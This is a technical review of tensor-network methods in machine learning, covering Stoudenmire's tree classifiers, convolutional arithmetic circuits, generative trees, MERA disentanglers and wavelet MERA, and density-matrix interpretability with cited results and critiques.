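Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. Kernel PCA looks for these directions after applying a feature map, which lets it find combinations such as products of pixels. It usually avoids the enormous feature space by working with a kernel matrix, which has one entry, Φ(x)·Φ(y), for each pair of training images x and y. With the feature map (1, x), this entry is

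(1 + x₁y₁)(1 + x₂y₂) ⋯ (1 + x_N y_N)

For the dark and bright pairs above, the kernel matrix divided by the number of images is ½ · [1 1; 1 4]. Its eigenvalues are 2.151 and 0.349, the same as the nonzero eigenvalues of ρ₁₂. The nonzero eigenvalues always match because both matrices come from the same singular value decomposition of the data. However, the kernel matrix for the 60,000 MNIST training images has 3.6 billion entries, and doubling the number of images would quadruple it. The computation required by the tree algorithm grows only linearly with the number of images and pixels.

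If the tree discarded nothing, each layer would only rotate the data, and the last round would diagonalize the full covariance matrix exactly, which is kernel PCA. With truncation, the last round can use only the directions that earlier rounds kept, so the result approximates kernel PCA. Stoudenmire notes that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the dataset.

We can expect the leading directions to be useful for classification. By the representer theorem, the best weight tensor for many training objectives is a weighted sum of the training images' feature vectors, so a direction in which no training image has any component gets no weight. If training also penalises large weights, directions with very small eigenvalues contribute little. But this argument does not depend on the labels, so a direction with a small eigenvalue may still be the one that separates two similar digits.

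### Results on digits and clothing

Stoudenmire tested the method on full-size MNIST images with the feature map (1, x). In the first two experiments he computed all the layers below the top tensor without labels. He then trained only the top tensor to predict the digit, by minimising the squared error.

A third experiment used labels indirectly. Stoudenmire first trained a linear classifier, wrote its weights W as a matrix product state, and formed a second covariance matrix from them, ρ_W, by adding up W·Wᵀ for the ten digits. After scaling both matrices to have trace 1, he built the tree from the mixture

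μ·ρ_W + (1 − μ)·ρ

with μ = 0.5. The isometries then keep directions that matter to the linear classifier as well as directions that carry much of the data. For Fashion-MNIST he used μ = 0.9 and only four tree layers, with a matrix product state of bond dimension 300 in place of the top tensor.

| Dataset and method | Cutoff ε | Size of the indices entering the top | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
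|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no labels below the top | 10⁻³ | 107 and 151 | 98.75% | 97.44% |
| MNIST, no labels below the top | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 328 and 444 | 99.68% | 98.08% |
| MNIST, mixed with a linear classifier | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 279 and 393 | 99.80% | 98.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, mixed, chain on top | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | up to about 30 each | 95.38% | 88.97% |

The second row shows that statistics gathered without labels can preserve most of what a digit classifier needs. The top tensor combines 328 × 444 = 145,632 numbers for each image, compared with the 2⁷⁸⁴ entries of the original feature vector. Accuracy and size are both sensitive to the cutoff, though. Lowering it from 10⁻³ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ roughly tripled the size of both top-tensor indices. In the first experiment, the bond dimensions grew from about 3 above the first layer to 15 between the sixth and seventh, with most of the growth near the top.

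Mixing in the linear classifier raised the test accuracy by three images out of 10,000, which is too few to matter. The useful result is that it matched the earlier accuracy with a top tensor about a quarter smaller. On Fashion-MNIST, the linear classifier alone reached 83 per cent, so the tree and chain together added about six percentage points. Stoudenmire lists published results of 87.6 per cent for a small convolutional network, 89.9 for AlexNet, a larger one, and 93.7 for GoogLeNet, the best he knew of. (Valverde and colleagues give 89.9 per cent for Stoudenmire's tree, but that is his figure for AlexNet.)

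Stoudenmire read the pixels row by row, so the lower layers merge runs of consecutive pixels rather than small square patches. The first layer merges two pixels that are side by side, the second covers runs of four, and the fourth covers runs of 16. A pixel and the one directly below it are 28 places apart in this order, so they cannot share a block before the fifth layer. The Fashion-MNIST tree has only four layers, so the chain on top has to capture every vertical relationship. Some of the tree's 49 blocks also span two rows. The second block, for instance, contains the last 12 pixels of the first row and the first four of the second. Even horizontal neighbours can fall on opposite sides of a block boundary, which is the problem that MERA's disentanglers address.

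The pixels a tensor covers therefore do not necessarily form a natural part of the picture. A feature in the fourth layer is also a polynomial in 16 pixels with up to 65,536 terms, and Stoudenmire did not examine what these features represent.

Stoudenmire suggested that choosing the lower layers from the statistics of the data might help a model generalise, since he used no other regularisation. Trees trained entirely on labels provide some indirect support for this. Chen and Barthel shrank the MNIST images to 16 × 16 pixels and built trees whose tensors each merge a 2 × 2 patch. Trees with a bond dimension above 4 fitted the training images increasingly well, but their accuracy on the validation images stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. This evidence is weak because the two studies also differ in the shape of the tree and the size of the images.

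Chen and Barthel addressed the overfitting differently, by requiring each tensor to be a sum of r terms, each a product of one vector per index. The smallest r that can represent a tensor exactly is its CP rank. A tensor that merges four blocks has five indices, so with a bond dimension of 12 it has 12⁵ = 248,832 entries if unrestricted, but needs only 5 × 12 × 12 = 720 numbers if restricted to r = 12. Test accuracy reached 98.3 per cent on MNIST and 88.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Randomly dropping some of the terms during training raised the Fashion-MNIST accuracy to 90.3 per cent.

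### Trees as convolutional networks

Writing the tensors as sums of products also reveals a close connection with neural networks. Suppose that one block has the feature vector u and its neighbour has v. A general tree merges them by

z(γ) = Σ T(γ,α,β) · u(α) · v(β)

summing over α and β. If T is a sum of products, this becomes

z(γ) = Σₖ c(γ,k) · [Σ_α a(α,k)·u(α)] · [Σ_β b(β,k)·v(β)]

The calculation takes linear combinations of the features at each location, multiplies the results from the two locations, and then takes linear combinations of the products. In convolutional network terms, the entries of u and v are channels, the linear combinations are 1 × 1 convolutions, and the multiplication is a form of pooling, which combines the values at neighbouring locations into one. Ordinary convolutional networks pool by taking the maximum or the average, and also apply a nonlinear function to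 each value.

Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, call networks of this kind convolutional arithmetic circuits. The linear combinations are convolutions in the strict sense if all locations in a layer share weights. Every convolutional arithmetic circuit is a tree tensor network, and the converse holds given enough channels, because any r × r × r tensor is a sum of at most r² products. Stoudenmire's algorithm can therefore also train these circuits largely without labels.

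Cohen and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks need fewer units than shallow ones. They compared the deep circuit, which merges two locations at a time, with a shallow circuit that has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes one linear function of each of the N inputs' feature vectors and multiplies the results together. The shallow circuit's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

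Their theorem concerns a deep circuit whose weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, a shallow circuit needs at least r^(N/2) hidden units to compute the same function, where r is the smaller of the input feature vectors' length and the number of channels in the first layer. With fewer units, it cannot approximate the function to arbitrary accuracy. For N = 64 inputs and r = 2, a deep circuit that predicts ten classes has roughly 530 parameters, while the shallow one needs about 4.3 billion hidden units.

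A simple function shows where the exponential comes from:

f(x) = (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) ⋯ (1 + x_{N−1}x_N)

A tree computes each bracket in its first layer and multiplies them in the layers above. Expanding the function gives 2^(N/2) terms, and the shallow circuit needs a separate hidden unit for each.

To prove that no cleverer arrangement exists, we can write the weight tensor as a matrix, with the odd-numbered inputs as rows and the even-numbered ones as columns. One hidden unit of the shallow circuit corresponds to a matrix of rank 1, so Z units produce a matrix of rank at most Z. In the deep circuit, the first layer joins one row input to one column input and gives a matrix of rank r. Each further layer multiplies two such blocks, which squares the rank, from r to r², r⁴ and finally r^(N/2). Each of these layers also adds up several such products, which could lower the rank by cancellation,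 but Cohen and colleagues show that this happens only for a set of weights with zero volume.

The result is stronger than most earlier ones, which only gave examples of particular functions that benefit from depth. It also holds when the deep circuit shares weights between locations and the shallow one does not. Sharing weights severely limits a shallow circuit because its output no longer depends on the order of its inputs. A deep circuit with shared weights can still take position into account.

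But the theorem does not show that a tree is better than a matrix product state, because it compares the tree with a shallow circuit, which is much weaker than a matrix product state. A matrix product state can compute the product of brackets above with a bond dimension of 2, since it only has to carry one pixel's value to its neighbour before starting again with the next pair. The theorem also does not cover functions learned from real data, which are not random draws, or establish whether training can find good weights. And a shallow circuit that cannot match a function to arbitrary accuracy may still approximate it well enough for practical use.

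The theorem also does not fully carry over to ordinary convolutional networks. Cohen and Shashua showed in *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) that the advantage of depth no longer covers almost all functions when the networks use ReLU, the common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. They took this as a sign that arithmetic circuits could outperform ReLU networks if someone found an effective way to train the circuits.

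*Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) describes a more recent architecture that gives up some of the tree's structure to handle larger images. Each block of the network multiplies two linear functions of its input, entry by entry, and adds a linear function of the result to the original input. This doubles the degree of the polynomial, so L blocks unfold into a tree with 2ᴸ leaves. Every leaf is a copy of the entire input, not a single pixel, so a position in the tree no longer corresponds to a patch of the image. Nie found that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network according to their mean and spread, improves accuracy. However, a network that uses it is no longer equivalent to a tensor network and no longer guaranteed to compute a polynomial.

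### Trees that generate images

A tree can also model the probability of an image. *Tree Tensor Networks for Generative Modeling* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a tree as a Born machine, squaring its output to get probabilities. Since a tree has no loops, it has a canonical form like that of a chain, in which all tensors but one are isometries. The normalising constant Z is then the sum of the squared entries of the remaining tensor. Training and sampling work much as they do for a chain.

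One study trained chain and tree tensor networks on 50,000 black-and-white MNIST images and measured the average −ln p on 10,000 test images, where p is the probability the model assigns to an image and a lower average is better. One tree took the pixels row by row, while another grouped them in two dimensions so that each tensor covered a compact area.

| Model | Largest bond dimension | Test loss |
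|---|---|---|
| Matrix product state | 100 | 101.5 |
| Tree, pixels row by row | 50 | 96.9 |
| Tree, pixels grouped in two dimensions | 50 | 94.3 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | – | about 86.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | – | about 84.8 |
| PixelCNN | – | 81.3 |

The better tree's loss is 7.2 lower than the chain's, so it gives a typical test image about 1,300 times the probability. Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the difference. By a rough count, the chain has about 16 million and the tree has at most about 17 million, because the bonds in its lowest layers are small. Replacing the chain with a tree improved the loss by 4.6, and grouping the pixels in two dimensions improved it by another 2.6, so Stoudenmire's row-by-row order may also have reduced his classifiers' accuracy.

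The three neural networks still did clearly better than either tensor network. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, also computes its probabilities exactly, so its lead does not come from an approximation in the measurement. Cheng and colleagues suggest that convolution gives neural networks better built-in assumptions about images.

The chain reproduced the correlations between nearby pixels but missed the long-range ones in the data, while the tree captured both. In another test, Cheng and colleagues trained each model to memorise ten random patterns. A tree with a bond dimension of 10 succeeded for every pattern length they tried, but a chain failed on long patterns even with a bond dimension of 12. A chain of bond dimension 10 can represent any ten patterns exactly, so the failure must come from training. They suggest that training becomes less efficient because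 the middle bond of a long chain gets saturated.

Researchers have to choose how to group the inputs before training such a tree, which is easy for pixels but much harder for data with no obvious layout. *Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* (2025) proposes trees whose shape adapts to the data. These trees model the probability directly with non-negative tensors instead of squaring an output, so one can treat a bond's values as hidden states, as in a hidden Markov model.

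## What does MERA add to a tree?

A tree divides its inputs into blocks, and neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of a block boundary may not meet until the top. In a binary tree over a row of 1,024 pixels, the adjacent pixels 512 and 513 first share a block at the top tensor. Any dependence between them has to pass through all nine layers below, which uses up bond dimension that could have gone to larger-scale structure. MERA's disentanglers handle such a dependence in the layer where it first appears.

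### Four sites and one boundary

The smallest example has four sites, each with an index that is 0 or 1. The tree merges them in the blocks (1,2) and (3,4). Physicists write |00⟩ for the array that has a 1 at position (0,0) and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that sites 1 and 4 are both in the state |0⟩, while sites 2 and 3 share the state

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

The array for all four sites then has two nonzero entries, at 0000 and 0110, both equal to 1/√2. As a matrix with rows indexed by block (1,2) and columns by block (3,4), it has two equal singular values. A tree therefore needs a bond of dimension 2 from each block.

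A disentangler acts on sites 2 and 3 before the blocks merge. With rows and columns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, we can use

u = [1 0 0 1; 0 √2 0 0; 0 0 √2 0; 1 0 0 −1]/√2

This matrix turns (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 into |00⟩. The full array becomes |0000⟩, which has a single nonzero entry, so bond dimension 1 is enough for both blocks. No information is lost, because u is reversible. The dependence between sites 2 and 3 is now encoded in u instead of the bonds.

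If sites 1 and 4 shared the state instead, a disentangler on sites 2 and 3 could not affect it, and both blocks would still need dimension 2. Disentanglers are meant to handle dependence close to a boundary, while the bonds carry the rest up to larger scales.

In a machine-learning model with the feature map (1, x), the same array is the weight tensor of f(x) = (1 + x₂x₃)/√2. Applying the disentangler u to both the weights and the features leaves f unchanged. One of the new features for sites 2 and 3 is f itself, and the new weights select it. Because u computes the interaction between x₂ and x₃, the tensors above it don't need to.

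Many other disentanglers would have worked equally well. The example requires only that u send one particular direction to |00⟩, and u can rotate the other three directions among themselves in any way. Most of the sixteen numbers in u therefore reflect an arbitrary choice.

### Disentanglers in physics

*Entanglement renormalization* (Vidal, 2007) introduced disentanglers to fix a flaw in existing renormalization methods, which merged sites much as Stoudenmire's tree merges pixels. A merging step should leave a system unchanged if it looks the same at every scale. With these methods, however, each merged site needed more values than the sites it came from, and after enough steps the calculation became too large to carry out.

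Vidal tested his method on the quantum Ising chain, a line of spins (tiny magnets) in a magnetic field. At a critical field strength, the chain looks the same at every scale, and the entropy between a block of L spins and the rest grows as about (1/6)·log₂L bits. With disentanglers, the entropy stayed small and constant from layer to layer. Eight values per merged site kept the truncation error below 5 × 10⁻⁷ at every step, for blocks of up to 16,384 spins. Vidal estimated that the same accuracy without disentanglers would need 500 to 1,000 values for the largest blocks.

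That greatly reduces the number of tensor entries, even though a disentangler is a big tensor. With eight values per site, a disentangler has 8⁴ = 4,096 entries and an isometry that merges two sites has 8³ = 512. With 500 values per site, the isometry alone would have 500³ = 125 million.

Disentanglers can also bring each layer of a MERA closer to describing a single scale. *Algorithms for entanglement renormalization* (2013) explains that without them, the coarse-grained description keeps some of the original small-scale detail. Two systems that differ only in irrelevant details therefore remain distinguishable after any number of merging steps. Even in the third layer of a tree, a tensor may still pass on some information about a single input at the edge of its block.

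The drawback is that the input regions overlap, whereas the blocks of a tree never do. A disentangler mixes in one more site on each side of a block, so a value in the first layer of a binary MERA depends on four inputs, one in the second layer on ten, and one in the third on 22. Neighbouring values in the third layer share 14 of their 22 inputs.

### Loops that cancel

Disentanglers create loops, and networks with loops usually take a lot of computation to contract exactly. MERA avoids part of this problem by restricting its tensors. For real tensors, the isometries satisfy wᵀw = I, as in a tree, and the disentanglers satisfy uᵀu = uuᵀ = I.

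Suppose the squared output of a MERA is a probability, as in a Born machine, and we want the probability that one site has the value 1. We draw the network together with its mirror image and join the two at all the remaining sites, which sums over their values. Wherever a disentangler meets its mirror image, the two multiply to the identity and drop out. The isometries above them then meet their mirror images and drop out as well, leaving only the tensors connected upwards to the chosen site.

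This set stays narrow because, as Vidal points out, a quantity involving three neighbouring sites becomes one involving at most three neighbouring sites in the next layer up. At most two disentanglers and three isometries remain per layer. For 1,024 sites and ten layers, that is at most 50 of the roughly 2,000 tensors. If we sum over every site, everything cancels except the top tensor, so the normalising constant Z is the sum of the top tensor's squared entries.

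However, this cancellation needs two copies of the network. A classifier's output, W·Φ(x), and the amplitude Ψ(x) of a complete image each involve only one. Contracting a single copy from left to right, as one does with a chain, cuts at least one bond in every layer. With ten layers and a bond dimension of 8 throughout, the intermediate result could have 8¹⁰ entries, or about a billion. Chains and trees can compute both exact probabilities for a few pixels and the exact output for a whole image with little computation. A MERA can do the same for the probabilities, but its exact output for a whole image, which is usually what we want in machine learning, soon becomes impractical to compute as the layers and bonds grow.

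### A MERA made of wavelets

In *A Multi-Scale Tensor Network Architecture for Classification and Regression*, Reyes and Stoudenmire (2020) used wavelets to build a MERA whose layers have a known meaning. Wavelets, which are standard in signal processing, split a signal into a smoothed copy at half the resolution and the detail needed to restore the original. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, smooths by adding two neighbouring values and dividing by √2. The Daubechies-4 wavelet smooths by taking weighted sums over overlapping groups of four neighbouring values.

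A tree can compute the Haar wavelet, but overlapping groups require disentanglers. In the construction by Reyes and Stoudenmire, one disentangler acts on inputs 1 and 2 and another on inputs 3 and 4. An isometry then merges sites 2 and 3. An angle θ_U sets how much each disentangler exchanges between its two sites, and an angle θ_V sets how the isometry weights the two sites it merges. Each input reaches the output by one route, so its coefficient is a product of two factors. The table uses θ_V = π/12:

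| Input | Route | Formula | θ_U = π/6 | θ_U = −π/6 | Daubechies-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | moves to site 2 | −sin θ_U · cos θ_V | −0.483 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| x₂ | stays at site 2 | cos θ_U · cos θ_V | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| x₃ | stays at site 3 | cos θ_U · sin θ_V | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| x₄ | moves to site 3 | sin θ_U · sin θ_V | 0.129 | −0.129 | −0.129 |

Reyes and Stoudenmire state θ_U = π/6, but their formulas give the right signs only for θ_U = −π/6. Their disentangler matrix, applied to column vectors, gives the right signs at π/6, so the error is in the formulas and probably did not affect the experiments.

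Setting θ_U to zero turns the disentanglers into identity matrices and the MERA into a tree. With θ_V = π/4, this tree computes the Haar wavelet. Given the signal 1, 2, 3, 4, the tree merges the two middle values and discards (3 − 2)/√2, or about 0.71. The MERA layer discards −0.129x₁ − 0.224x₂ + 0.837x₃ − 0.483x₄, which is zero for any straight line, so it loses nothing from such a signal.

All of this holds only to first order in the inputs. With the feature map (1, x), the MERA layer also acts on products such as x₁x₂, and it treats them differently from a wavelet transform. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is 0.837 × 0.224 − 0.483 × 0.129 = 0.125 in the product of two neighbouring Daubechies-4 outputs, but sin θ_V · cos θ_V = 0.25 in the MERA layer. Reyes and Stoudenmire note that the match is good when the inputs in a product are far apart, and they accept the corrections for nearby inputs as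 part of their method's definition.

The model has a trainable matrix product state on top of the wavelet layers. Contracting even a single copy of a MERA takes a lot of computation, so the training method stores the features of each example as a chain of tensors, applies the tensors of a layer one at a time, and reduces the bond dimensions with truncated singular value decompositions. The result is approximate, though the paper describes it as very accurate.

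### From coarse to fine

Each MERA layer is a linear map on the features, so one can run it backwards on the weights. If L is the top layer and W the weights trained above it, then

W·(LΦ) = (LᵀW)·Φ

The right-hand side is a model that acts one layer further down, on twice as many sites, and gives the same outputs. To compute LᵀW, Reyes and Stoudenmire apply the transposed isometries to the chain of weights, then the transposed disentanglers, and split the resulting tensors so that each has one site again. They then continue training at the finer scale. Ordinary neural networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, so this method does not apply to them directly.

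They first tried this by classifying ten-second sound recordings as coming from a bus or a beach, with 234 training clips of each. Each clip had 441,000 samples, which they padded with zeros to 2¹⁹ and shortened with 12 or 14 ordinary Haar steps, leaving 128 or 32 values for the MERA. Accuracy fell as they added Daubechies-4 layers, so the coarse-graining removed information the classifier needed. They got better results when they trained at the coarse scale, projected the weights down one layer and trained again than when they started from random weights at the finer scale.

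Reyes and Stoudenmire found a narrower gap between training and test accuracy with 14 Haar steps than with 12, and conclude that coarse-graining improves generalisation. This is not evidence that disentanglers help, because the Haar steps come before the MERA, and a model with a quarter as many inputs is less able to overfit anyway.

We can infer from the scale roughly which frequencies this classifier uses. After 12 Haar steps, each value is a scaled average over about 0.09 seconds of sound. A 440 Hz tone completes about 40 cycles in that time, so its average is close to zero. The model can therefore hardly be using an engine's pitch, and must depend mostly on changes too slow for people to hear.

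The other task was to predict the next day's temperature at the Fisher River from a block of preceding days, using daily averages from 1988 to 1991. Again, the average error grew with the number of wavelet layers, and training first at a coarser scale helped. In both tasks, the comparison fixed the number of training sweeps at the finer scale, so the projected models received extra training at the coarse scale. Coarse sweeps take less computation because the chain is half as long, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain would remain if total computation were equal.

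The MERA layers in these experiments are interpretable, at least to first order, because each one keeps a smoothed copy of the signal at half the resolution. But Reyes and Stoudenmire built in that behavior when they set the angles, and they trained only the matrix product state on top. They leave training the MERA layers to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether a MERA would find meaningful scales if it had to learn them from data.

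### Trained MERA layers in a neural network

Hallam, Grant and colleagues had already trained the tensors of a MERA in *Compact Neural Networks Based on the Multiscale Entanglement Renormalization Ansatz* (2017). They used it to compress a convolutional network that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They replaced two fully connected layers, whose weight matrices were 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 64, with MERA layers. Each new layer arranges its 4,096 inputs as an array with 12 indices of two values each, then applies small tensors to these indices in the pattern of a MERA.

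Unlike an isometry, each tree tensor has two outputs. One goes up to the next layer of the tree and the other goes directly to the output, so the first of the two MERA layers keeps the detail that a normal MERA would discard. Hallam and colleagues started from random orthogonal matrices and trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that does not by itself keep matrices orthogonal.

They compared MERA with tensor trains and with a narrow pair of ordinary layers, and trained every network ten times. The parameter counts below cover only the two replaced layers, and the accuracies are averages with standard deviations:

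| Replaced layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fully connected | 17,039,360 | 88.9% ± 0.2 | 61.8% ± 0.7 |
| Narrow, fully connected | 20,800 (CIFAR-10) or 41,600 (CIFAR-100) | 86.5% ± 0.8 | 53.4% ± 0.6 |
| Tensor train | 672 | 87.9% ± 0.2 | 57.9% ± 0.6 |
| MERA | 552 | 88.5% ± 0.1 | 58.4% ± 0.6 |

On CIFAR-10, 552 parameters perform almost as well as 17 million. Hallam and colleagues report a compression factor of about 14,000, which is lower than these counts imply because it also covers the final layer that produces the class scores. The whole network shrinks by a factor of 58, since the convolutional layers keep their nearly 300,000 parameters.

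MERA clearly beats the tensor train on CIFAR-10, but its lead on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance. We can't credit the disentanglers with the CIFAR-10 lead, because Hallam and colleagues did not test a tree without them. Such a tree might also have beaten the tensor train, as trees beat chains at generating digits.

### A MERA for tiny objects

Kong, Liu and Henao (2021), in *Quantum Tensor Network in Machine Learning*, trained a two-dimensional MERA as the whole classifier. In two dimensions, blocks touch at their corners as well as along their sides, so the physics scheme in *Entanglement renormalization in two spatial dimensions* (2008) applies one set of disentanglers at the corners and another across the sides before merging each block. Kong and colleagues use a simpler pattern that alternates disentanglers on four sites with isometries that merge four sites into one.

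They were interested in images where the relevant object is very small. In NeedleMNIST, the model has to detect a handwritten 3 among other digits on a black background. The 3 occupies a patch that covers 19.1 per cent of a 64 × 64 image and 4.8 per cent of a 128 × 128 one. In LIDC, a collection of 1,018 lung scans, the model has to detect whether a scan contains a lesion. Lesions cover 1.32 per cent of the image on average.

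| Dataset | Two-dimensional MERA | Convolutional network | Neural network with a tensor-network layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| NeedleMNIST, 64 × 64 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| NeedleMNIST, 128 × 128 | 71.4% | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| LIDC | 76.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The MERA scored higher only on the larger of the two digit patches. It scored lower on both of the harder cases that motivated the work, though Kong and colleagues call the results promising. They give no error bars or parameter counts, so a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence. The best result on LIDC came from a neural network that contained a different kind of tensor network.

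The MNIST result is the most informative because it can be compared with those of other tensor networks. Stoudenmire's tree reached 98.1 per cent and the matrix product state of Stoudenmire and Schwab 99.0 per cent. A MERA with its disentanglers set to the identity is a tree, so adding disentanglers to a given tree cannot reduce what it can represent. The MERA's low accuracy must have another cause, such as small bond dimensions or poor training. Kong and colleagues trained all the tensors together by gradient descent and found that convergence depended heavily on the learning rate and the spread of the starting values. They suspect that this method is not ideal for a MERA.

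### Switching the disentanglers off

Training the same model with and without disentanglers is the obvious way to find out what they contribute. Gurkanli and Spannowsky (2026) attempted this in *Quantum-Inspired Tensor Network Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, using simulated jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Their model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it only on ordinary jets, so that a large reconstruction error would flag an unusual one. The encoder takes 48 particles with three numbers each and repeatedly merges them in pairs, leaving 24, 12, 6 and then 3.

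The unusual jets in the test came from top quarks. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet has a larger error than a randomly chosen ordinary jet. Over eight runs at the strongest compression, the full model reached an AUC of 0.800 ± 0.005, compared with 0.792 ± 0.014 when every disentangler was fixed to the identity. Gurkanli and Spannowsky acknowledge that this difference is not statistically resolved.

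Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about MERA. A MERA disentangler acts across the boundary between two blocks, but in this model it acts on the same pair of particles that the next tensor merges. Multiplying the pair by a 6 × 6 matrix U and then by a 3 × 6 matrix W is the same as multiplying it by the single 3 × 6 matrix WU, which the model without disentanglers could learn directly. The decoder has the same redundancy. The disentanglers raise the parameter count from 1,781 to 5,021 without letting the model compute any new function, so they can only affect training. Gurkanli and Spannowsky describe this difference in wiring and say that their results do not apply to standard MERA, but they still present the comparison as a test of what disentangling contributes.

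They also report that the trained disentanglers end up far from the identity, at an average distance of 1.59 on their normalised scale. A random rotation would be about 1.41 away on average, so the distance alone is not evidence that the disentanglers have learned something useful.

There is better evidence that the hierarchy itself matters. When Gurkanli and Spannowsky ordered the particles so that neighbours in the list were close together in the jet, the model's AUC at the strongest compression was 0.780, compared with 0.702 for a random order. (These figures come from a separate set of runs.) With the local ordering, the model also beat an ordinary autoencoder with three times as many parameters. But the ordinary autoencoder did much better with the other orderings, reaching 0.82 to 0.835, higher than any result of the MERA-inspired model.

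### Computing disentanglers instead of training them

*MERACLE* (Batselier, Cichocki and Wong, 2019) computes disentanglers without gradient descent, by converting an existing tensor train into a MERA one layer at a time. The user sets a limit on the relative error, and the algorithm chooses bond dimensions that keep within it. The first version of the algorithm produced valid disentanglers but did not make the bonds as small as possible, so they added an iterative step that searches for disentanglers that reduce the bonds of the next layer, as u does in the four-site example. This step is based on the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to find the rotation that brings one matrix as close as possible to another.

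In principle, one could train a chain by sweeping, which works well, then convert it to a MERA to see which dependences are local and which reach the higher layers. Batselier and colleagues were interested in storage and did not apply this conversion to a trained classifier. They point out that a MERA saves storage only if its bonds stop growing from layer to layer, and whether they do depends on the tensor.

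Trained MERA models are still rare. Valverde and colleagues mention variants with several coarse-graining paths and an application to finding anomalies in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. Chains are the most common shape for compressing neural networks. The 2026 review *When AI meets quantum information* attributes the limited use of other shapes in large language models to contractions that take more computation, a poorer fit with common network designs and less mature training methods.

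Some recent work applies MERA to quantum data, which is closer to its original purpose. *Quantum data generation in a denoising model with multiscale entanglement renormalization network* (2025) generates new quantum states by using MERA layers to shrink a noisy state and expand it again. *Terminal-Register Certification for Finite-Measurement Learning of Multiscale Quantum States* (2026) trains circuits shaped like a chain, a tree and a MERA to reproduce the states of a 16-spin Ising chain from measurements. The chain and the tree each have 225 adjustable parameters, and the full MERA has 390. The comparison therefore includes a second MERA whose tensors share parameters, so that it also has 225. This separates the effect of the disentanglers from the effect of having more parameters.

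## What have people learned by inspecting trained tensor networks?

People who inspect trained tensor networks have mostly learned about the inputs, such as which values are typical and which inputs depend on each other. They have learned much less about the bonds, partly because only the inputs come with names. Anyone can understand the probability that an email contains a certain word, but the 37th value of a bond means nothing until somebody works out what it represents.

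### The reduced density matrix

The main studies use Born machines, which square the output Ψ(x) to get a probability, and they all start from the same calculation. For a single input, the calculation combines two copies of the network and sums over all the other inputs. The result is a d × d matrix ρ, called the reduced density matrix. If the input is a bit, the diagonal of ρ contains the probabilities of 0 and 1. Leaving two bits out of the sum gives a 4 × 4 matrix with their four joint probabilities on its diagonal. Fixing some of the other inputs at known values, instead of summing over them, gives conditional probabilities.

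The eigenvalues of ρ are the normalised squared singular values for the cut that separates this input from all the others, so they give the entanglement entropy of that cut. Physicists call it the on-site entropy. For two inputs A and B, the mutual information is

I(A;B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

where S(AB) is the entropy of the pair.

Statisticians calculate entropy and mutual information from probabilities alone. The network versions also depend on the off-diagonal entries of ρ, so their values can differ from the statistical ones. In each of the four small models below, every bit is 0 or 1 with probability ½. A string's amplitude is the value of Ψ before squaring.

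| Model | On-site entropy | Mutual information of two bits, from the network | Mutual information of two bits, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits, all amplitudes ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent bits, amplitude of 11 changed to −½ | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Two bits that are always equal | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Three bits with odd parity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The first two models give every string the same probability, so no data could distinguish them. Yet the on-site entropy is zero in the first and maximal in the second. In the parity model, any two bits are independent, but the network's mutual information between them is well above zero. The on-site entropy is a better guide there, because any two bits determine the third.

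Both problems have remedies. Ordinary mutual information can be computed from the diagonal of the two-bit matrix alone, so it takes no extra work. Models of continuous inputs can avoid the ambiguity over signs if the features are polynomials and all the numbers are real, because the probability density then determines Ψ up to a single overall sign.

### Cyber-attacks, heartbeats and spam

In *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024) trained a chain on computer logs from real attacks. The logs covered five days and 674,704 events, of which 1,007 belonged to reported incidents. Each event had 23 features, derived from fields such as the user, the process and the outcome. The chain had a bond dimension of about 120 and learned from the earliest 70 per cent of the harmless events. The system flagged any event to which the chain gave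 a very low probability. To explain why an event stood out, Aizpurua and colleagues used the probabilities of single features, their entropies and the mutual information between them.

They report that the chain rivals autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) at detection and is much easier to interpret. They call reduced density matrices "easily readable right away" and say that a neural network's weights need an additional method such as Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. This comparison is uneven because a reduced density matrix summarises the probabilities that the chain assigns, so it should be compared with a neural network's outputs rather than its weights. The chain's own weights are the entries of its tensors, which are no more readable than a neural network's weights. The real difference is that one can compute the summary exactly for a chain.

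The preprocessing also affects how readable the summary is. Aizpurua and colleagues list principal component analysis as one of their steps. It replaces the original fields with mixtures of them, and a probability for a mixture is hard to relate to any one field in the log.

*Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks* (Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer, 2025) extended the method to continuous data and to tree tensor networks. The models were trained without labels on data that was 95 per cent regular samples and 5 per cent anomalies. Each of the paper's three datasets shows a different kind of explanation.

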